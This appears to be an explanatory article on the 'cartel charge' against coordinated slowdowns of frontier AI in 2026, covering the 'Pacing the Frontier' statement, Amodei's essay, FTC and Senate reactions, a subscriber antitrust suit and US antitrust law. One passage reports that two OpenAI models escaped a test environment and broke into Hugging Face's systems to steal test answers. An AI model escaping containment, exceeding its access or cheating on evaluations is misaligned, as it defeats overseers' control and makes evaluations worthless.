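# Government-enforced limits on AI development as safety advocates' answer to the cartel charge

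## What is the cartel charge, and how do safety advocates answer it?

The cartel charge is an objection to proposals that artificial intelligence (AI) companies slow down together. Since mid-2026, senior people at the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned that the technology may soon advance faster than anyone can control it, and some have asked for a way to slow down jointly. Critics reply that rivals who agree to hold back their products form a cartel, whatever their stated reason. Many AI safety advocates, who campaign against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, accept much of that criticism. They hold that competition pushes every developer to hurry, whether shareholders, a charity or a government owns it. They therefore want governments to set the limit by statute and treaty, rather than companies settling it among themselves.

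The argument became a practical political issue in September 2026, when the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US government to let competitors coordinate. Within a week, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US competition law, had expressed suspicion, and two Republican senators had rejected the idea. Four consumers had also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

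### Developers, races, pauses and cartels

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable general AI systems. The American companies in this dispute are Meta and the four that the consumers sued. A government laboratory or nonprofit that trained equally capable models would also count.

In a race, each developer moves faster or spends less on safety because it expects its rivals to do so. A table shows why a race is hard to leave. Suppose two developers each choose to go slowly or fast, and each gives the outcome an illustrative score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

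| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer goes slowly** | 3 for each | 1 for the developer, 4 for the rival |
| **Developer goes fast** | 4 for the developer, 1 for the rival | 2 for each |

If its rival goes slowly, a developer gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slowly. If its rival goes fast, it gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. Going fast gives a developer more in both cases, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios used in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

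In a coordinated pause, several developers stop specified work at the same time and on the same conditions. This is an attempt to reach the square in the table with 3 for each. Pacing is a looser term for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development, perhaps slowing it without stopping it. Company leaders mostly speak of pacing, while many campaigners want a pause or a longer halt.

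A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output, fix prices or divide a market. In the 1990s, for example, the main producers of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, fixed its price and divided sales volumes among themselves. Cartel members face the same incentives as racing developers. They all do well if everyone holds back, but each does better by secretly selling more than its share. Cartels therefore need some way to catch and punish cheats, and so would a coordinated pause.

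The similarity explains why people so readily make the charge. If the cases differ, it is in how they affect people the table leaves out. Farmers pay more when lysine producers limit output, and they get nothing in return. If AI developers hold back, their customers wait longer for better products but may also escape a disaster that the developers would not have had to pay for. Advocates of a pause think avoiding that disaster matters far more than the delay. Their critics doubt that the disaster would happen, or that the companies are the right people to weigh the risk.

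### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, made the first prominent call for a coordinated pause. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own new AI company that July.

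In this episode, public pressure with no enforcement behind it did not change anyone's plans, even though one of the people applying it was about to become a competitor. Safety advocates often treat this as proof that appeals to companies fail, but it is weaker evidence than that, because the laboratories turned down a request from outsiders and never made an agreement with one another that later broke down.

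The next large statement came from employees of several frontier developers, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. In a few sentences, they made a single request, for Washington to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

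They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors and each generation builds the next faster than people could. Their worry had recently grown after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

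The statement's weight came from its signers, who included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the total at 1,224 and relayed a count by employer of 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staffs. The signers were therefore a small minority, though senior people were heavily represented among them. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was absent. By 4 August the number had passed 1,300, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), in which the New Jersey congressman called for mandatory rules.

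In the sentence most relevant to the cartel dispute, the signers wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. People at AI companies had often said this about companies. By adding countries, the signers conceded that the problem would remain even if American firms reached an agreement, so they addressed their request to a government. Among the signers, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should determine the pace of progress. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, noted in passing that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

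Not all safety advocates welcomed the text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the signers were "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Soares and the signers disagree about remedies, since he wants governments to stop AI development and they wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing it.

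Amodei moved from preparation to action on 12 September 2026, in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet. A slowdown that bought "even an extra year or two", he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) sets out the plan, which had three parts:

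- Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access that an employee has, so that somebody could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once and alone, with desks, badges and laptops for the evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards, with the US government potentially issuing waivers so that they could do so without breaking antitrust law.
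- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so that companies in China and elsewhere did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

Altman and Musk both answered warmly. The second part of the plan brought the word cartel into the discussion. An antitrust exemption lets competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise punish, and a narrow one is also called a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and thought government mediation would help. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

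How well the charge fits depends on the scope of the cooperation. Executives who agree on when to release the next model, or how fast to train it, are restricting output, while engineers from two companies who compare notes on how a model escaped its test environment are not. An antitrust waiver for the engineers' meetings could be harmless in itself and still provide cover for the executives' agreements, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone could keep the two separate.

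### The charge against private agreements

Opponents of the waiver come from different political traditions and want different things. Anti-monopoly writers regard concentrated private power as a danger in itself and see the request for a waiver as an attempt to get more of it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. They do not object to companies talking about safety, and they propose a way to structure such talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Their position raises the question of what a waiver would add, besides permission to do what competition law exists to prevent, if rivals can hold useful safety talks under suitable rules without one.

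The left-wing form of the charge starts from Anthropic's position in the market. Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race when the essay appeared, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* The company was preparing to go public, was speaking of a potential market of $30 trillion and had just had two profitable quarters. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry is genuine but thinks it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since it was not strong enough to delay the share sale. In his view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which is asking the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

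Karpf's sharpest argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose ruinous fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in will either earn industry salaries, and so depend on the industry's money, or earn far less than the employees they work beside and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to audit the energy company Enron before its collapse. Karpf argues from incentives and analogy, since the scheme was only five days old when he wrote. His criticism of Amodei also leads, surprisingly, to what safety advocates ask for, because if monitoring fails for lack of government enforcement, the obvious remedy is government enforcement.

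It is less clear that a slowdown would favour the leading company. A halt to all new training would suit the leader because it would keep the companies in their current order. A ceiling on capability would let the others catch up while the leader waited, and the leader would forgo the most sales. Karpf's suspicion applies most strongly to a plan drafted by the leader, who can choose between these designs.

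The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of the technology industry, holds a broader version of this view. Its researchers focus on who holds power over AI. In their view, a handful of companies already decide what gets built and on whose terms, and an agreed slowdown would leave the same companies deciding, with official permission to do it together. A person can make this objection without taking a position on whether the catastrophic risks are real.

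On 15 September, three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson put the charge more bluntly. He said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation. He gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His remark was still the first public sign of how the Trump administration saw the proposal.

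Ferguson was objecting to the combination of an exemption and costly regulation. A cartel is threatened by members who cheat and by newcomers who enter the market to sell what the members are withholding. An exemption would let the incumbents make their agreement openly, and costly regulation could keep newcomers out. Each request might be innocent by itself, but together they would supply much of what a durable cartel needs. By October the administration was calling this "moat-digging", Law360 reported. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects an established firm from challengers.

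*Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) quotes two Republican senators who used even stronger language on the day Ferguson spoke. Josh Hawley of Missouri said there was "no world" in which he would consent to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Ted Cruz of Texas told AI executives that if they were about to destroy the world, "how about, don't", and accused them of trying to lock in monopoly status by warning of the end of the world.

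Officials were divided, though. Earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Opponents of the exemption can also still favour regulation. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill in the same week (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later Hawley used a hearing to call for new AI rules and for legal liability when AI agents attack other systems. That put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ferguson and Hawley both reject a private pact, but Hawley wants Congress to act, while Ferguson is wary of regulation too.

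### Motive, effect and authority

Critics who use the word cartel may mean that the companies want a slowdown in order to profit, that a slowdown would reduce competition, or that private firms have no authority to decide on one. Speakers switch between these claims, often within a sentence, but each rests on different evidence and needs a different remedy.

The claim about motive is the most popular and the hardest to settle. It has some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for stock market debuts that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that describes its product as powerful enough to seize the internet is also advertising it. But some of the people who give the warning gain nothing from it. Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". Suspicion about motive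 is a good reason to read a company's draft rules closely, but it does not show whether the danger is real, because a self-interested warning can be true.

The claim about effect applies even if every executive involved is sincere, because an agreement to improve products more slowly still gives customers worse products than competition would have, at least for a time. The consumers who sued the four companies evidently saw this, since, as Stan observes, their complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. This is the critics' strongest factual point. A coordinated slowdown is meant to reduce competition over speed, and Amodei would not have needed a waiver if the law had no bearing on it. The open question is whether the safety gained is worth the competition lost.

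The claim about authority would hold even if the answer were yes. A slowdown of frontier AI would affect medicine, employment and national defence, and nobody elected the people who would be agreeing to it. This is the central question for Karpf and AI Now, and it is part of Hawley's complaint about three or four companies. Several of the insiders agree. One OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes praised the July statement for asking the government to do what the laboratories cannot do on their own. But the claim also counts against leaving matters as they are, because unelected private firms already decide the pace of AI development whenever they choose to accelerate.

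### The reply, step by step

Safety advocates who want government limits, among them PauseAI, a campaign group that seeks a treaty to halt the most dangerous training, can agree with the critics that a private pact is the wrong instrument. Their reply to the cartel charge has four steps:

1. The pressure to race comes from having rivals, and it does not depend on who owns the developer.
2. A developer that slows down alone therefore loses ground, and one that promises its rivals to slow down has a reason to break the promise. Voluntary restraint fails.
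3. Only states can bind every developer, including the unwilling ones: by statute at home, and by treaty with one another.
4. The limit should therefore come from law and treaty, and not from an agreement between firms.

Any two developers who rank the four outcomes in the table's order are caught in the trap, whether or not they are companies, so ownership matters only if it changes the ranking. Even a conscientious developer, such as a charity, may prefer joining in to losing honourably, because it reasons that if it stops, a careless one will lead, and that this would be worse for everybody. Benton described former colleagues in just that position: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. A government that fears a foreign rival can reason in the same way.

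Much of the support for this step is testimony from people inside the race, for whom "we had no choice" is a convenient belief. Cruz's advice to stop directly challenges that belief. Advocates answer that one company's exit would change who leads the race without ending it. That is plausible while several others are close behind, but less so if the leader is far ahead. Karpf raises a subtler problem. He blames the race on market share and investors' cash, and Amodei also wrote that commercial incentives spur it. If they are right, a developer without investors would feel less pressure, so ownership would matter after all.

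Racing pressure explains why no company wants to slow down alone, but it does not show that rivals cannot slow down together, and some business cartels have held for years. To conclude that voluntary restraint will fail, one must also assume that companies cannot monitor one another well enough, or punish breaches hard enough, to sustain an agreement when the reward for breaking it is very large. Nolan reports experts' view that the laboratories themselves want government-backed guidance so that a neutral party can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

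The charge and the reply are in some tension. Someone who fears an effective cartel must believe that the companies can restrain one another. An advocate who says that voluntary restraint fails believes that they cannot, which implies that a private pact would soon collapse and do consumers little lasting harm. The two fears are compatible only if a pact would last long enough to reduce competition in ordinary products but collapse when a decisive advance came within reach. That worry is coherent and perhaps realistic, but few people on either side state it.

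Safety advocates turn to states because states can impose penalties. In the table, going fast always beats going slowly by one point. A promise doesn't change those scores, but a binding rule can, meaning a limit that carries penalties and applies whether or not a developer consents. If the penalty takes more than one point from any developer that goes fast, going slowly becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither developer has to trust the other. Such a rule works only where the state can enforce it. No authority can penalize both the United States and China, so their governments face the same choice as the companies in the table. A treaty between them would need another way to make going slowly the better choice, which is why advocates put so much effort into verification, the methods by which each party checks that the others are complying.

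The conclusion also depends on the judgement that the danger is grave enough to justify slowing down at all, which the argument does not establish. Someone who thinks the risk is remote can accept everything about races and penalties and still oppose all limits. The reply is best read as saying that if anyone is to limit the pace of frontier AI, it should be a government.

On this reading, the reply directly addresses the claim about authority. A legislature has an authority to set limits that a meeting of chief executives lacks. Voters can remove its members, and its rules bind companies that would never have joined a pact. Hawley's position suggests that this argument can persuade a real opponent, since he rejects the exemption but wants Congress to legislate.

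The reply only partly answers the claim about motive. The case for a statute does not depend on Amodei's sincerity, and campaigners with no shares in any laboratory can make it. But companies lobby over statutes too, so a suspicious reader will want to know who drafted the bill. Amodei was still urging Congress to adopt his own proposals at the start of December 2026. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

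The reply cannot rebut the claim about effect. A law that slows every frontier developer reduces competition at least as much as a private agreement to slow down, and probably more, because anyone who breaks the law risks a penalty. Ferguson's complaint that regulation shields incumbents also applies. Advocates have to concede the loss of competition and argue that safety is worth it.

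## Why might antitrust law forbid a pause agreed by companies but allow one required by statute?

American antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to a limit that a legislature could lawfully impose on all of them. The most relevant provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade. A company that decides alone to stop training a model does not violate Section 1, even if its customers are worse off, because it has made no agreement with another firm.

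The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, though only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private businesses and consumers, who file most of the suits. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses. A company that joins an agreed pause could therefore be sued by its own subscribers as well as by the government.

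### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw most business contracts, since a bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one mill restrains its trade with the others. The Supreme Court has long read the section to ban only unreasonable restraints. In most cases, judges apply the rule of reason, which means they examine an agreement's purpose and effects and weigh its benefits for competition against the harm. Defendants often win these cases.

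A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the plaintiff does not have to prove harm and the defendants cannot argue that it was justified. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output normally fall into this group. The lysine producers could not have defended themselves by showing that their price was fair.

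The per se rule saves courts from studying agreements that are almost always harmful. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), although it chose not to apply the rule in that case. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court accepted that colleges must agree on some things, such as the size of the field, or they would have no contest to sell. It therefore judged the television plan under the rule of reason, but still ruled against the NCAA.

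Whether a coordinated pause belongs in the per se group depends on what counts as output. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes output restrictions in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) as agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products or services. An agreement among developers to stop training and releasing models comes very close to that description. The developers could answer that a halt to training takes nothing off the market, because subscribers keep the models they already have. But the description also covers development, and a plaintiff could argue that subscribers pay partly for the improvements that competition would bring.

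The companies would do better to argue for the rule of reason. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule because judges lacked experience with the type of arrangement, or because the product could not exist unless competitors cooperated, as in college football. The first ground is plausible for an AI pause, but the second is harder to argue because the companies have sold rival models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

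### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence faces an awkward precedent. In the 1970s, the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers barred members from competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that endangered public health and safety.

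The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". No court had found that low bids were harmless, but the justices held that judges should not decide whether competition serves the public, because Congress had already decided that it does when it passed the act. Defendants may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry.

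The usual argument for a pause is that competition over speed tempts developers to skimp on safety, which could harm the public. This has the same form as the engineers' argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might nevertheless find frontier AI different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The risks do differ in scale, but harm to outsiders does not by itself set AI apart, since people who cross a bridge are not the engineer's clients either.

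A defence lawyer might instead argue that cooperation on safety makes the market work better, because customers buy more readily when they can trust a common test. That argument would suit shared testing but would be difficult to extend to an agreement not to build the product.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead bases his analysis on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe a scheme with five steps:

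1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find security holes in software or to develop new biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not deploy it, and stops work on similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
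4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months regardless of test results. Under this scheme, only a failed test starts a pause, and Alaga and Schuett want the threshold set high enough that this rarely happens. They leave it to others to define the threshold and to say which models count as similar. Those gaps matter for competition as well as safety. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals and that a lagging one might want a pause to catch up, risks that would also worry an antitrust lawyer.

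They describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself | Little |
| Mutual agreement | The other developers | The developers together | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
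| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | More defensible, but still resembles a joint restriction |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | None from obeying the law |

In the first version, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, outsiders raise concerns, and each company decides whether to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because the companies have not agreed to anything. Rivals may watch one another and act alike without forming a conspiracy. The Supreme Court relied on that principle in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), when it threw out a complaint against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. But Alaga and Schuett like this version least, since a single developer that ignored the pressure might cause severe harm.

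In the second version, developers sign a contract promising to commission outside tests, tell one another about failures and pause together, and anyone who breaks the promise pays a penalty. Felstead thinks a court could well treat this as a plain agreement to restrict output. Alaga and Schuett suggested that each developer could instead sign separately with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They imagined that this would avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts. They were probably too hopeful, because courts have long been willing to find an agreement among rivals who each sign up with the same intermediary on the understanding that the others will too.

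Felstead has a similar doubt about the shared auditor, whom all the developers authorise to test their models. If one company's model fails, the auditor tells the others to stop work, so a failure at one firm reduces the output of its competitors. He believes the companies would have a respectable argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent, used objective tests and had no discretion. Although its legality is uncertain, Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared auditor in the near term, because they think it would bring much of the benefit of a legal duty and has a realistic chance of adoption.

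For the long term, they recommend the fourth version, in which a statute requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator can investigate and impose fines. They note that it is also the only version in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision. On its legal risk, Felstead says only that developers who pause because the law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

### The features that make a pause work also prove the agreement

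Felstead concludes that a pause is likely to hold only if developers commit themselves, notify one another of dangerous results, verify that the others have stopped and punish those who have not. A court could use the same features to establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Members of an ordinary cartel try to leave no records, but developers who wanted a credible pause would have to keep a contract, notices and inspection reports, all of which a plaintiff could ask to see.

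In June 2026, months before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Felstead finds these conditions sensible, but observes that a pause on such terms looks like a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when they will bring products to market.

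The obvious legal precautions tend to weaken the pause. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments independently, without discussing them, and not to mention pausing when they warn one another about a dangerous capability. They also advise against retaliating when a developer refuses to take part. A company that followed this advice could neither ask its rivals whether they would stop nor punish them for continuing, so it would face the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with the same payoffs.

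Some effective pauses might be legal despite the paradox. The shared auditor, for example, keeps verification and some enforcement, and might survive under the rule of reason. Felstead's ratings are predictions drawn from cases about telephones, football and engineering. His more practical point is that a company's chief lawyer has to advise before any court has ruled. Even if the companies would eventually win in court, a pause could expose them to years of litigation, claims for triple damages and suits by state officials who need not follow federal enforcers. Felstead supports safety cooperation between laboratories, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

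It is harder to establish how much this fear holds companies back. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that worry about regulators may explain the restriction. Commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. A company that did not want to pause could also use antitrust law as an excuse.

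### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI services sued without waiting for a formal pact, filing a proposed class action on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

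The plaintiffs allege that the four companies made their agreement mostly in public and mostly in one day. They cite Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving replies the same day from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. They also treat the July statement by AI employees as an early stage of the coordination. They claim that slower progress harms subscribers by making a paid subscription worth less than it would be under competition.

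According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself for safety. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Rowley sounds much like the safety advocates on who should set the limits.

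The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Companies can conspire in public, but praising a rival's essay is not obviously a promise to do what it recommends. Amodei was still asking for a waiver, which suggests that he thought no agreement had been made yet. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs, because he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting to give the public confidence in its safety. The plaintiffs can read that as a decision to go ahead together, but it can also mean that each company would admit outside evaluators on its own, which nobody claims is illegal.

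The July statement is even weaker evidence, because its signers were asking the US government to act, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. To win damages, subscribers must also show that they lost something, which will be difficult unless the companies actually slowed down. As of 21 September, the suit was still a proposed class action, and no judge had decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers or whether the companies had broken the law.

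### Does existing law already leave enough room?

Many antitrust specialists think companies can cooperate on safety without any change in the law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, gives their answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under the present rules. Another was confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

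The steelmakers in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) illustrate what that contributor had in mind. A private fire-safety association was about to vote on a proposal to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited new members, brought them to the meeting and had them vote the proposal down. The Supreme Court let a plastics manufacturer's antitrust claim against one of the steelmakers stand.

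The optimists have a good case for most kinds of safety cooperation. Felstead's own list includes joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety research, common technical standards and pauses. Only a pause necessarily requires a company to hold back a product. A federal statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual loss. Another, from 2015, protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they intend to challenge it.

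These tools are much less useful for a pause. The research statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. A business review letter states what the Justice Department intends to do, but private plaintiffs can still sue. There is also less general guidance, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so his later suspicion of an exemption does not necessarily mean he opposes clearer rules. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work between AI laboratories.

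The Chamber's contributors therefore disagree with Felstead less than their confidence suggests. They say that courts can recognise genuine safety cooperation, but leave open whether an agreed slowdown would qualify. One contributor, citing the engineers' case, was troubled by the idea that it might. If officials could excuse a loss of competition because it made people safer, this contributor argued, they would soon have to consider every other social goal that somebody thought justified such a loss. Another concluded that the real choice was about how to make frontier AI safe. This contributor said the major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to do so, and preferred regulation in advance to any exemption. Safety advocates recommend something very similar, though this contributor's reason was a dislike of antitrust exemptions.

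### Why a statute is different

A binding rule removes the need for an agreement. If Congress orders every frontier developer to stop work when a model fails a specified test, each company must stop because the law requires it, even if it has never spoken to a rival. Felstead calls such compliance "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". Congress also wrote the Sherman Act and can depart from it in a later statute. The engineers could have asked legislators, though not a court, to decide that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

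Whether a restriction on output violates antitrust law can depend on who imposes it. In the 1930s and 1940s, California limited the raisins that growers could put on the market, in order to keep prices up. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court assumed that the programme would have been illegal if the growers had set it up by private agreement. But it upheld the programme because the state had adopted and enforced it, and Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to cover the acts of state governments.

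However, informal government approval does not exempt an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their plan and approved it. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity unless Congress had authorized the approval. In *California Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court struck down a state system that enforced wine prices set by producers but never reviewed them. A law that only told AI developers to agree on the terms of a pause among themselves might also fail to protect them, especially if a single state passed it.

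These cases also matter for Amodei's waiver. He wrote that the government would only need to permit the companies' conversations, not take part in them. If an agency gave that permission without a statute authorizing it, the agency would in effect be promising not to sue. Four subscribers in California and Florida could still sue, so secure protection would have to come from Congress.

Whether a mandate removes the antitrust risk also depends on how it is drafted. In Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, the law obliges a developer to pause when its own model fails, and the regulator then alerts other developers, "asking them to also suspend similar activities". A company could safely decide alone to comply, but if it first asked its rivals what they would do, the antitrust risk would return. A legislature could remove this doubt by ordering the other developers to stop.

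Companies may also campaign together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railways had paid for a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly asking the government to act, even when they hope to damage a rival. This protection does not cover a sham, in which a company uses the process of petitioning to harass a competitor and does not care about the result, or a private agreement that companies carry out while they wait for the government's answer. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause, but they cannot safely begin one together in the meantime.

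The legality of a compulsory pause does not show that it would be wise. The railways kept their protection regardless of their motives, so a self-interested campaign for an AI statute is as lawful as a public-spirited one. California's raisin programme was legal even though its purpose was to raise raisin prices.

The legal answer also applies only in the United States. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union separately bans agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a joint commitment to pause could violate it. An American statute would not determine how European authorities treat any further promises the companies made to one another, and it could not compel a laboratory in China to stop.

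## Why do safety advocates doubt that companies can restrain one another?

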